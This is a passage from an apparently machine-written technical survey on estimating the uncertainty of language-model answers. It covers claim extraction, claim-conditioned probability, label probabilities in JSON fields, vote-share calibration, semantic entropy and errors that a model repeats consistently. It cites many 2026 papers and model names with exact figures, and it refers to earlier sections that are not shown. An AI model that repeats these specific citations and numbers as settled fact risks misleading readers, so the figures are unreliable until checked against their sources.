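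Sentences take the least computation to identify because ordinary software can find them without a language model. But "The Forth Bridge, a steel railway bridge near Edinburgh, opened in 1964" makes at least four claims, and only the opening date is false. Bouchard and colleagues used a language model to extract claims from long responses and got about five per sentence. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were, because one false claim is usually enough to make a sentence false.

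Extracted claims are reworded, so a method that uses token probabilities has to match each claim back to the original text. The matches can overlap. For example, the words "Forth Bridge" belong to all four claims above. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, highlight the tokens of doubtful claims but leave a token unmarked if it also belongs to a reliable claim. In the example, they would highlight only the part about 1964.

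A trained model can also find the spans directly. In *SpanUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained one that reached an F1 (precision and recall combined) of 0.91, compared with 0.61 for sentence boundaries and 0.65 for sliding windows of 20 tokens. The reference spans came from a language model, and a proposed span could count as a match with an overlap of only 0.3, so the scores measure rough agreement with how that model splits text.

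Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, save time by splitting only some sentences into facts. They compare each sentence with other responses to the same prompt, using a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral. They keep a sentence whole if the average result is entailment or contradiction. If the result is neutral, they split the sentence when the entailment and contradiction probabilities differ by more than 0.1, and otherwise drop it as irrelevant. This took about 60% less time than splitting every sentence.

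Dropping neutral sentences is risky, though. If the model invents a prize that no other response mentions, the others neither support nor contradict it, so the sentence may not affect the final score. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that NLI errors could make the method skip false content, but this can happen even when the NLI model is correct.

### Token probabilities within a claim

The aggregation rules from the previous section also work on the tokens of a single claim. Amit and colleagues found that the sum of log probabilities gave the best ranking of both the smallest units and whole lines. Fadeeva and colleagues found in preliminary tests that the highest entropy of any token in a claim worked noticeably better than the average. Averaging entropy over a span did poorly in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, with an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.60 on five models.

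One reason for the poor result is that token probabilities mix several kinds of doubt. Fadeeva and colleagues separate three. A model may be unsure which kind of claim to make next, such as whether to give a person's year of graduation or field of study. It may be unsure how to word the claim, or unsure of the fact itself. Only doubt about the fact suggests an error, and their claim-conditioned probability tries to isolate it:

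CCP(word) = P(alternatives with the same meaning) / P(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

The method takes the most likely alternatives to each word and uses an NLI model to compare the text containing each alternative with the original text. Alternatives that entail the original count as having the same meaning, and those that contradict it count as different answers to the same question. The method ignores neutral alternatives because they would have started a different claim.

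Suppose the model has written "The Forth Bridge carries" and continues with "trains".

| Next word | Probability | NLI verdict | Same meaning | Same kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trains | 0.40 | Original word | Yes | Yes |
| railway (as in "railway traffic") | 0.20 | Entails | Yes | Yes |
| cars | 0.20 | Contradicts | No | Yes |
| about (as in "about 200 trains") | 0.20 | Neutral | No | No |

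The plain token probability is 0.40, while the claim-conditioned probability is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The uncertainty of the whole claim is 1 minus the product of its words' claim-conditioned probabilities, with words such as "the" fixed at 1. The product still falls as a claim gets longer, but much less than the raw likelihood, because choices between wordings with the same meaning no longer lower it.

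Fadeeva and colleagues tested claim-conditioned probability on biographies from seven models in four languages, and it clearly beat the simpler measures. In *Kernel Token Contradiction*, Dentan, Canesse and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 16 models and four European languages and found that it was still the best overall. But when it flagged only the most suspicious claims, enough to catch up to a fifth of the false ones, on average 69% of the flagged claims were false. Running the NLI model can also take as long as generating the response.

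Dentan and colleagues replace the NLI model with word statistics from Wikipedia. Tokens that often appear next to the same words, such as "699" and "499" in prices, can usually replace each other, so the method treats them as contradictory. It treats tokens with different neighbours, such as "an" and "the", as compatible. The method combines these relations with the token probabilities in a matrix and calculates the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues, −Σ λ log₂ λ. For two equally likely tokens, the entropy is 1 bit if they fully contradict each other and near zero if they are compatible.

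This raised the precision on the most suspicious claims from 69% to 78%, and the method ran at least 8.2 times as fast without a graphics processor. Synonyms also tend to share neighbours, which could make harmless alternatives look contradictory. Dentan and colleagues checked 100 pairs of synonyms, and their measure rated these pairs as considerably more compatible than pairs of merely related words.

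Neither method can detect an error that the model makes with high confidence. In the bridge task, "1964" is far more probable than any alternative, so its claim-conditioned probability is close to 1.

### Labels in structured output

Many systems have the model fill in named fields, often in JSON, instead of writing prose, so each field is a ready-made unit to score. If a field must contain one of a few labels, the probability of a label is the product of its token probabilities, including the token that ends it.

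Suppose a review field allows "approve", "approve_with_changes" and "reject". The first token is "approve" with probability 0.90 or "reject" with probability 0.10. After "approve", the model closes the field with probability 0.40 or generates "_with" with probability 0.60. The remaining tokens are certain.

| Label | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.90 × 0.40 | 0.36 |
| approve_with_changes | 0.90 × 0.60 | 0.54 |
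| reject | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A developer who reads only the first token's probability would record 0.90 for a label that the model would choose 54% of the time. The geometric mean is also misleading, at 0.86 if "approve_with_changes" takes four tokens including the closing mark. Averaging over the whole JSON object would be even worse, because the brackets and field names are nearly certain and would hide uncertainty about the label.

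The product works better here than in prose because each label has only one permitted wording. If the field also accepts "Reject" with a capital letter, the developer should add the probabilities of the two spellings.

Software that enforces a list of labels can distort the probabilities too. It usually blocks tokens that don't fit and rescales the probabilities of the rest. If the model would have written "unclear" with probability 0.70, "approve" with 0.20 and "reject" with 0.10, blocking "unclear" raises the other two to 0.67 and 0.33. The developer can no longer see that most of the probability was on an answer the list doesn't allow. Adding an "unclear" label would keep that information.

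The order of the fields matters as well. If the model fills in a "reason" field before the label, the reason will often determine the label, and the label's probability may then be close to 1. That probability measures how well the label fits the reason, which could itself be wrong.

### Checking claims against other samples

A developer who can't see token probabilities can sample more responses to the same prompt and check whether they support each claim. Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with five models from Google, OpenAI and Meta. They used 500 prompts asking for biographies and 400 asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model graded each unit against the relevant Wikipedia article.

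The simplest method gives a claim s the average probability that each of m sampled responses y₁, …, y_m entails it:

score(s) = (1/m) × Σ P(y_j entails s)

A second method compares each sentence with the most similar sentence in every sample. A third builds a graph that links each claim to the samples that entail it, then scores the claim by how central it is in the graph. A fourth turns each unit into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how well the answers agree.

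The table gives each method's best AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The costs come from Bouchard and colleagues' formulas, assuming a response with 25 claims in five sentences and either ten samples or five repeat answers per question.

| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | NLI or similarity comparisons | Extra generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.79 | 0.67 | 250 | 11 |
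| Claim graph | 0.80 | 0.67 | 750 | 31 |
| Questions about claims | 0.65 | 0.59 | 125 | 176 |
| Sentence against whole samples | 0.68 | 0.59 | 50 | 10 |
| Sentence against closest sentences | 0.63 | 0.60 | 250 | 10 |
| Questions about sentences | 0.68 | 0.58 | 50 | 65 |

Checking claims against whole samples came within 0.01 of the best AUROC in all ten combinations of model and dataset, so the graph's extra computation improved results very little. Using more than five samples also made almost no difference. Claims were consistently easier to judge than sentences, probably because a sample may support one part of a sentence and contradict another.

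Questions worked badly for single claims because many questions have several right answers. Bouchard and colleagues give the example of a claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the system asks for her profession, "comedian" and "writer" are also correct, so disagreement among the answers doesn't mean the claim is wrong. Asking whether she was an actor gives the answer away. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu also question the model about its output, but they combine agreement between samples with a measure of faithfulness within each sample. They report better results than earlier methods on two long-form datasets.

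A claim's score also depends on how the scorer treats samples that don't mention the claim. Suppose three of ten samples clearly entail a claim and the other seven don't mention it, and the NLI model gives each of those seven a 2% chance of entailment and a 2% chance of contradiction. The average probability of entailment is 0.31, while the average probability of no contradiction is 0.99. A third method divides each sample's entailment probability by the sum of its entailment and contradiction probabilities, then averages the results, which gives 0.65.

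Average entailment had the highest AUROC of the three in all ten combinations. For these prompts, a claim's absence from other responses seems to be evidence against it, perhaps because a model tends to repeat the facts it has learned well and invents different details each time. Counting absence against a claim would be less suitable for a prompt with thousands of possible true answers, where two good responses might have few claims in common.

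Few of the claim scores were well calibrated (ECE was rarely below 0.1), so a developer would need to calibrate them before using them as probabilities.

### Training a scorer on spans

Sampling ten more responses for every user takes a lot of compute. Zhang and colleagues do the sampling once, to train a small probe that predicts the result from the hidden states of a single response. The probe has about 25 million parameters and adds less than 3% to the time the model takes to process the text.

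To make the labels, they generated one main response and 20 samples for each of 20,000 prompts. A language model then judged whether each sample supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the samples that took a position:

label = contradictions / (supports + contradictions)

With 12 supporting samples, 4 contradicting and 4 silent, the label is 4/(12 + 4) = 0.25. A claim with three supporting samples and 17 silent ones gets a label of 0, the lowest possible uncertainty, although it would count as doubtful under the entailment average. If every sample is silent, the claim is left out of the data.

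The probe predicted disagreement among samples with an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.94 on five models. Five people also judged 2,000 spans from Qwen3-14B as correct or incorrect, which is better evidence of whether the probe finds false claims. The table shows the error rate among the spans left after removing the least certain ones.

| Method | All spans kept | 80% kept | 60% kept | 40% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
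| SpanUQ | 18.6% | 10.5% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Simpler probe, given the correct spans | 18.6% | 12.8% | 9.4% | 7.1% |
| Mean token entropy | 18.6% | 15.2% | 13.1% | 11.8% |
| Model's stated confidence | 18.6% | 16.4% | 15.0% | 13.5% |

Removing a fifth of the spans nearly halved the error rate, but removing more brought smaller gains, partly because the probe's labels were imperfect. People judged 5.8% of the spans in the lowest-disagreement group to be false, so even a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would have about that error rate among the spans it scored as most reliable. The model often repeats these errors in every sample. Of the spans with high disagreement, 22.3% were true.

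Developers need access to the model's hidden states and must train a new probe for each model. Zhang and colleagues tested the method only on factual claims in English.

### Ranking claims within one response

The AUROCs above don't show whether a score can find the false claims within a single response. Suppose two responses have ten claims each. In the first, nine claims are correct and all ten score 0.9. In the second, one claim is correct and all ten score 0.3.

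| Pairs of one correct and one incorrect claim | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in the first, incorrect in the second | 81 | Right order |
| Both in the first | 9 | Tied |
| Both in the second | 9 | Tied |
| Correct in the second, incorrect in the first | 1 | Wrong order |

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 18/2) / 100 = 0.90. Within either response it is 0.50, because all its claims have the same score. The score would be very useful for deciding which response to send to a reviewer, but no use for deciding which claim to delete.

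Zhang and colleagues' comparison included SelfCheckGPT, a method that samples ten responses and checks their consistency. It gave each response a single score, which they copied to every span. Its pooled AUROC on Qwen3-14B was 0.81, even though a score that is the same for every span can't rank spans within a response. They trained their own probe partly on pairs of spans from the same response, with a penalty for putting them in the wrong order. This directly trains the probe to rank spans within a response, which a claim-deleting system needs.

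Measuring ranking within a response requires reliable labels for every unit. Amit and colleagues calculate that if 10% of labels in a balanced set are wrong at random, even a perfect scorer would get only 0.90. Their benchmark, SALT (Single-answer Atomic Long-form Target), avoids such labeling errors because its six main tasks have exact, computed answers.

| Task | What the model must write | Prompts | Smallest units |
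|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 300 | 863 |
| Kronecker product | Each entry of one matrix times each entry of another | 300 | 8,618 |
| Code | The output of a Python function for a given input | 148 | 1,934 |
| First-order logic | Every variable whose truth value follows from the formulas | 400 | 8,410 |
| DNA translation | The complementary base for each base in a sequence | 300 | 28,972 |
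| Words collection | All words of one category in a passage, in order | 300 | 6,000 |

They ran more than 50 models on these tasks and averaged the results by task, so that the long DNA sequences didn't dominate. Within-response ranking was often close to chance on the smallest units, while pooled ranking was better for whole lines, such as a row of a matrix. The confidence values of correct and incorrect units overlapped heavily in every task.

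The grading may account for some of this. SALT compares units by position, so if a passage contains "red black yellow green" and the model writes "red yellow green", only "red" counts as correct. The model might reasonably give "yellow" a high probability because the colour is in the passage, even though it is in the wrong position. The gap between small units and lines was large in the words task and fairly small in DNA translation. Amit and colleagues mention position as one possible cause but don't claim to explain the gap fully.

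The best size of unit depends on how the system scores it, which is why these results differ from those of Bouchard and colleagues, who found small claims easier to judge than sentences. Token probabilities on a single number are noisy, and a line has more tokens from which to detect a problem. Agreement among samples is clearest for one claim at a time, because a longer unit can be partly supported.

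Reasoning may harm ranking less than the 23.3% fall in AUROC cited earlier suggests. An analysis in the appendix to the SALT paper gives much smaller median falls: about 2% when an ordinary model is prompted to reason, 5% for a reasoning model and 11.6% for a reasoning model that also receives the prompt. All these results show a loss, but its size is uncertain.

### Dropping weak claims

Once each claim has a score, a system can remove the lowest-scoring ones and have a language model rewrite the rest as a readable response. Bouchard and colleagues tested this method, called uncertainty-aware decoding, at thresholds that removed 10% to 90% of the claims. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, removing the lower-scoring half of the claims raised accuracy from 0.72 to about 0.90.

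The gain comes with a large loss of correct information. Of the 100 original claims, 72 were true, and of the 50 that the filter kept, about 45 were true. The filter therefore removed about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. That might be acceptable for a medical leaflet, but a researcher collecting leads might prefer to see all 100 claims with the doubtful ones marked.

A single threshold for all responses can also remove nearly everything from one response and nothing from another. That may be right if the first response is about an obscure person and most of it is invented. But if the scores rank responses well but not the claims within each response, the filter mostly determines which subjects the system will discuss. Later sections cover how to choose thresholds and when they can have a statistical guarantee.

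Bouchard and colleagues also warn that the shorter text may look more trustworthy than it is, because readers no longer see the doubtful claims. Their software therefore returns the original response and every claim's score along with the edited version.

### Combining the claim scores

How to combine claim scores depends on what the operator wants to know. Suppose a response has twenty claims, each with a calibrated 0.95 probability of being correct.

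| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the claims should be correct? | Mean of the probabilities | 0.95 |
| How many errors should there be? | Sum of the error probabilities | 1 |
| Is the whole response free of errors, if errors are independent? | 0.95²⁰ | 0.36 |
| Is it free of errors, if nothing is known about dependence? | Between 1 − 20 × 0.05 and 0.95 | 0 to 0.95 |
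| Is the date correct? | The score of that claim | 0.95 |

As with the five-claim paragraphs in the first section, the chance that a response contains no false claims depends on how errors are distributed across responses. It is 0 if every response contains exactly one false claim, and 0.95 if 5% of responses are entirely false and the rest are entirely true.

An average can also hide a single weak claim. If nineteen claims each have a 0.99 probability of being correct and one has 0.19, the mean is again 0.95. The chance that all twenty are correct can't be higher than 0.19, and it is 0.16 if the errors are independent. An operator who needs every claim to be right would want to look at the lowest score first.

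Errors tend to cluster within sentences. In the biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of claims were correct and a sentence had about five claims. If errors were independent and every sentence had exactly five claims, only about 20% of sentences would be correct, but 46% were. This check is rough because sentences vary in length and the graders judged claims and sentences separately.

Amit and colleagues have more direct evidence. When 15% of the earlier units in a response were wrong, the chance that the next one was right was only about 50%. Hard problems produce many errors, which could explain some of this, so they also edited the earlier part of DNA translations and had the model write the next unit again. In this task, the right answer never depends on earlier output. Even so, replacing correct units with wrong ones lowered the chance of a correct next unit by 23 percentage points on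 average, and correcting mistakes raised it by 12.

Clustered errors can greatly change the chance that the twenty-claim response is error-free. Suppose that each claim is right 99% of the time in 90% of responses, and 59% of the time in the other 10%. The overall accuracy is still 0.95, but the chance of a perfect response is 0.74, about twice the figure for independent errors. To find out whether errors are clustered or independent, an operator needs a set of whole responses marked as error-free or not.

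The combining rule that does best in tests likewise depends on the question. Bouchard and colleagues measured how well combined scores correlated with the share of correct claims in each response, and the simple mean did best overall. Using the minimum instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. This is expected, because the share of correct claims is itself an average. In the programming tests described earlier, where one mistake could make the whole program fail, the minimum usually ranked outputs better than the geometric mean.

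Zhang and colleagues let their probe learn how much weight to give each span. The resulting response scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the disagreement measured across samples. But better span scores didn't always produce better response scores. Giving the probe more direct access to the text of each span raised the rank correlation from 0.67 to 0.73 for spans but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.73 for responses.

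Luo and colleagues use a more elaborate rule, which sorts the units into themes and gives larger themes more weight. Each unit h has an uncertainty U(h) and belongs to theme k to a degree γ_hk, and its degrees sum to 1. The size of a theme is M_k = Σ_h γ_hk, and its uncertainty is the weighted average U_k = Σ_h γ_hk U(h) / M_k. The final score weights each theme by its size:

final score = Σ_k M_k U_k / Σ_k M_k = Σ_h U(h) / (number of units)

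The sizes cancel, and the themes drop out because each unit's degrees sum to 1. The published rule is therefore just the mean score of the units that the system kept. Yet Luo and colleagues report that removing the themes weakened the correlation with factual accuracy from −0.37 to −0.20 on LongFact, a set of prompts on varied topics. The formulas can't explain that change, so the two versions must have differed in some other way.

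## Agreement among repeated samples

When every sample ends in one short answer, such as a date or a number, a system can count how often each answer appears. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022. The model writes several reasoning traces for the same question, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. Software then extracts the final answer from each trace and selects the most common one. Voting often improves accuracy. Many systems also use the vote share as a confidence score, for example to decide whether to show the answer or pass the question to a larger model.

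### What the vote share estimates

Suppose a model answers "When did the Forth Bridge open?" twenty times, and fourteen traces give the answer 1890. The vote share, 14/20 = 0.70, estimates the probability that one more trace from the same model, with the same prompt and settings, would also give 1890. This is different from the probability that 1890 is correct. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* that a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

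Sampling settings alone can change the vote share. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so the share is close to 1 however little the model knows. The share can also understate how likely the most common answer is to be right. If 40% of samples reach the right answer and the rest are spread over many different wrong ones, the most common answer may nearly always be right even though its share is only 0.40.

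A vote share from a few samples is also an imprecise estimate of how often the model repeats itself. For a share q from n independent samples,

standard error = √(q(1 − q) / n)

For 14 votes out of 20, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 0.10, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The formula fails when the vote is unanimous, because it gives an error of zero. A model that gives an answer only 69% of the time will give it in eight out of eight samples about 5% of the time.

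Using the same samples to pick the winning answer and to measure its share biases that share upward. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. With five samples, the winner's average share is 0.70, because an answer that is over-represented by luck is more likely to win. Wang and colleagues study an alternative that picks the answer from one batch and measures its share in a second. In this example, the average falls to 0.54, which is the correct average for the answers the system picks. It is below 0.6 because the first batch sometimes picks B.

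It has been proved that the difference between the two scores disappears as the number of samples grows, and that the two-batch version has a lower calibration error when the top answers are nearly tied. A large gap between the scores therefore suggests a hard question. The disadvantage is that the second batch takes extra compute.

### Calibration on real models

How closely the vote share matches accuracy depends heavily on the model's training. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran more than 650 experiments on models from four families, drawing 50 responses to each question from two mathematics and two factual datasets. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly in a word or a sentence. Models trained further to follow instructions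 were often overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation with a base model that has a vote share of 0.70 on some set of questions but gets only 60% of them right. The model could predict its training text better by putting slightly less probability on every wording of its most common answer. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement remains. They conjecture that ordinary pretraining finds these improvements when they are easy to learn. For that, the model must be able to predict how its own answers will be distributed before it writes the first word. Such a prediction is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but not for a long calculation.

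The argument doesn't cover training that rewards preferred answers, which has a different objective. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and the one fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than the one that also had preference training.

Reasoning step by step also worsened the calibration of base models on mathematics. On school maths problems, they became underconfident because the most common answer was almost always right but often made up a low share of the samples. In instruction-trained models, reasoning can have the opposite effect. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that take both images and text, and found that reasoning improved the calibration of sample agreement in all sixteen comparisons. For Gemma3-4B on a set of pet photographs, the expected calibration error fell from 0.313 to 0.161. This is probably because these models give the same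 answer too often when they answer directly, and reasoning adds some variation.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined the GPT-4.1 family on harder questions. The 53 participants, in a graduate computer science course, drew 50 samples per question, 265,000 in total. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

| Model | Mean vote share | Winning answer correct | ECE | Questions with share of at least 0.8 | Wrong among those |
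|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.76 | 40% | 0.36 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.82 | 52% | 0.30 | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason | 0.79 | 58% | 0.22 | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 0.41 | 77% | 48% |

The largest model repeated its answers most often but was no more accurate than the mini version. A system that automatically accepted that model's answers at a share of 0.8 would have been wrong almost half the time. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record exact model versions. Ding then repeated the comparison on 48 questions, using one prompt and fixed versions, and again got an ECE of 0.41 for GPT-4.1. These models are now old, but an exploratory check on three newer Claude models, including Opus 4.7, found similar overconfidence.

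### Semantic entropy

Before counting votes, a system has to decide which answers are the same. This is simple for numbers and multiple-choice letters but harder for free text, where one answer can be worded in many ways. Nakkiran and colleagues had a language model reduce most free-text responses to a short standard answer. Another approach compares responses in pairs with a natural language inference model and groups two together if each entails the other.

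In 2023, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy, which builds on such groups. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. As McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, the system samples several responses, groups them by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. The formula is the same as for functional entropy, −Σ P(C) log P(C), but P(C) is now the probability that a response has meaning C. Suppose ten answers to the Forth Bridge question fall into three groups.

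| Meaning | Responses | P(C) | −P(C) log P(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890, the railway bridge | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 1964, the first road bridge | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 2017, the newer road bridge | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The sum is 0.90 in natural-log units. It would be 0 if all ten responses agreed and 2.30 (log 10) if they all differed.

This version estimates P(C) by counting. If token probabilities are available, the system can instead add up the probabilities of the responses in each group and divide by the total across all groups. If the sums for the three groups are 0.12, 0.03 and 0.01, the estimates of P(C) are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, and the entropy is 0.70.

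Entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed, while the vote share does not. If six of ten responses agree, the vote share is 0.6, but the entropy is 0.67 if the other four share one different answer and 1.23 if they all differ. Semantic entropy gives one score for the whole question, so a user who happens to see "2017" gets the same 0.90 as a user who sees "1890". A system that shows a particular response should therefore also count how many samples agree with it.

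Grouping errors can change the result considerably. "It opened in March 1890" entails "It opened in 1890", but not the reverse, so a rule that strictly requires entailment in both directions puts them in separate groups. If two of the six correct responses mention March, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.28 and the vote share falls from 0.6 to 0.4, even though all six agree on the year. If the inference model wrongly merges 1890 with 1964, the entropy drops to 0.33 and hides the disagreement.

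Newer methods use degrees of similarity instead of all-or-nothing groups. One connects the responses in a graph, weights each connection by similarity, and calculates a score from the eigenvalues λ of a matrix called the graph's normalised Laplacian:

effective number of meanings = Σ max(0, 1 − λ)

If the samples form three completely separate groups, each with a single meaning, the score is exactly 3. Partial similarities give values in between. *Fine-grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) also uses graded similarity, but with an entropy from quantum information theory. Its method separates uncertainty due to an ambiguous question from uncertainty due to the model's limitations.

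The choice of method strongly affects which questions look uncertain. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ranked a set of science questions by semantic entropy and by the eigenvalue score, and compared the 10% that each rated most uncertain. The two lists shared only about 24% of their questions, so replacing one method with the other would send mostly different questions to a reviewer. The low overlap doesn't show which method is better, and detectors that catch different errors can be useful together.

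### Missing meanings and duplicate answers

Ten samples may not include every meaning the model could produce. Entropy calculated from the observed groups is therefore too low on average, and McCabe and colleagues found this bias at the sample sizes that researchers normally use. They borrow a correction from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. The key number is f₁, the number of groups with only one response:

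estimated coverage = 1 − f₁/n

estimated number of meanings = k / coverage

Here k is the number of groups observed. In the bridge example, one of the three groups is a single response, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated number of meanings is 3.3. A corrected entropy multiplies each group's probability by the coverage, then gives more weight to groups that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

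corrected entropy = −Σ cP log(cP) / (1 − (1 − cP)ⁿ)

With c = 0.9, the result rises from 0.90 to 1.06. The coverage formula fails if every response has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues switch to the eigenvalue score in that case, and otherwise use whichever of the two estimates gives more meanings.

They tested the correction with five models and four datasets, using the entropy from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, the corrected entropy had a lower mean squared error in all twenty combinations. For Mistral 7B on biomedical questions, the error fell from 2.04 to 0.73. The estimated number of meanings also ranked wrong answers as well as or better than many methods that are more complicated. When a question has many correct answers, however, a large number of meanings doesn't indicate an error.

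Short answers often repeat across samples. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, found that 30% to 50% of sampled answers were duplicates when answers were only a few tokens long. A system that has only the text needs these duplicates to estimate how often the model gives each answer. But if it has the probabilities, drawing "1890" seven times is a wasteful way to learn that "1890" has a probability of about 0.7.

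Their remedy is beam search, which keeps the M most likely partial answers at every token and ends with M different candidates. Each candidate b gets a weight equal to its probability divided by the total for all the candidates. The uncertainty of the answer y that the system will show is then

uncertainty = Σ weight(b) × (1 − similarity(b, y))

Suppose the candidates are "1890" with probability 0.55, "1964" with 0.30 and "In 1890" with 0.10. If the system shows "1890" and the similarity measure counts "1890" and "In 1890" as identical, the uncertainty is 0.30/0.95 = 0.32. Running the search again gives the same result, but five random samples could easily give anything from 0 to 0.6.

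Beam search removes the random error but introduces a bias, because it ignores all the answers outside its list. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that this trade-off is worthwhile whenever the total probability of the M candidates is above 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.84 for ten candidates. Only 22.7% of the trivia questions they checked met this condition, but it is stricter than necessary. In their experiments, beam search improved the basic similarity score on average for all six models, though one model's prediction rejection ratio rose only from 0.477 to 0.478. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities.

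*Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a single response instead of repeated samples. It groups tokens with similar meanings in advance, then adds up the next-token probabilities within each group as the model writes.

### Errors the model repeats

A unanimous vote always has a share of 1 and a count-based semantic entropy of 0. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times, which gets the same score as naming Canberra three times. They argue that agreement methods are a form of clustering without labels, so they can measure how tightly answers cluster but not whether the answers are correct.

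*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied such errors. It called an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. Across nine sizes of Qwen and Llama models, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. The table shows how well several methods separated each type of error from correct answers when Llama 3.1 8B answered science questions.

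| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked to check | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same, plus a probe on a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows almost directly from how Tan and colleagues selected the errors. The errors in the last column all hardly vary, while some correct answers do, so the errors look more certain. Token probabilities also did poorly, which suggests that the model assigned high probability to many of these errors.

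Unanimous errors are common on hard questions. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) compared eight candidate answers to each question in four medical question sets.

| Question set | Unanimous questions | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA | 29% | 79.0% |

Newer general models have the same problem. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol gave the same answer under every tested ordering of the options on 80.9% of questions, and 21.5% of those answers were wrong. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, between 19% and 21% of such consistent answers were wrong. Reordering the options is a tougher test than plain resampling, because a model that favors option A whatever its content will agree with itself across samples but change its answer when the options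 move.

Taking more samples can't correct a model's preference for a wrong answer. If a model picks a wrong option 95% of the time, eight independent samples will all pick it 66% of the time. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that such preferences explained nearly all the agreement on wrong answers in open-weight models. GPT-4.1 models agreed more than such preferences could explain, but their samples came from a different procedure, so the reason is unclear.

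New evidence can help identify unanimous answers that are wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* describes a test that retrieves documents with arguments against the unanimous answer and asks the model again. Across three of the question sets, this overturned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong answers but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Just telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 answers. But the test still misses most errors. Suppose 150 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the documents overturn 20% of the wrong answers and 4% of the correct ones. The test then flags 30 wrong answers and 34 correct ones, and 120 errors remain.

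A second model is another source of evidence. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time, so Tan and colleagues added a probe on a second model. Different models' errors are not fully independent, though. Ding found that some GPT and Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

### Asking again within one trace

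Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, look for evidence inside a single reasoning trace. After the model finishes, the system removes the final answer, adds "The final answer is" to the end of the reasoning, and has the model complete the sentence. It then checks whether the second answer matches the first and how probable its tokens were. Because the system reuses the stored computation for the trace, this adds only about 2% to the response time.

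One paper gives the example of a model solving 3(x − 2) = 24. The model correctly works out that x − 2 = 8 and x = 10, but returns 8. It may have given "8" a high probability because the number appears in the working. When asked again from the same working, it answers 10, and the mismatch reveals the error. In the paper's experiments, the two answers matched for 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones.

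A small logistic regression, trained on answers known to be right or wrong, combines these signals with a summary of the token probabilities along the trace. Yu and colleagues tested it on five sets of mathematics problems with six models. The table gives response times relative to that of a single trace.

| Method | Response time | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Vote share, 2 samples | 1.18 | 0.765 |
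| Vote share, 4 samples | 1.58 | 0.855 |
| Vote share, 8 samples | 2.39 | 0.878 |
| TrAC, one trace | 1.02 | 0.894 |
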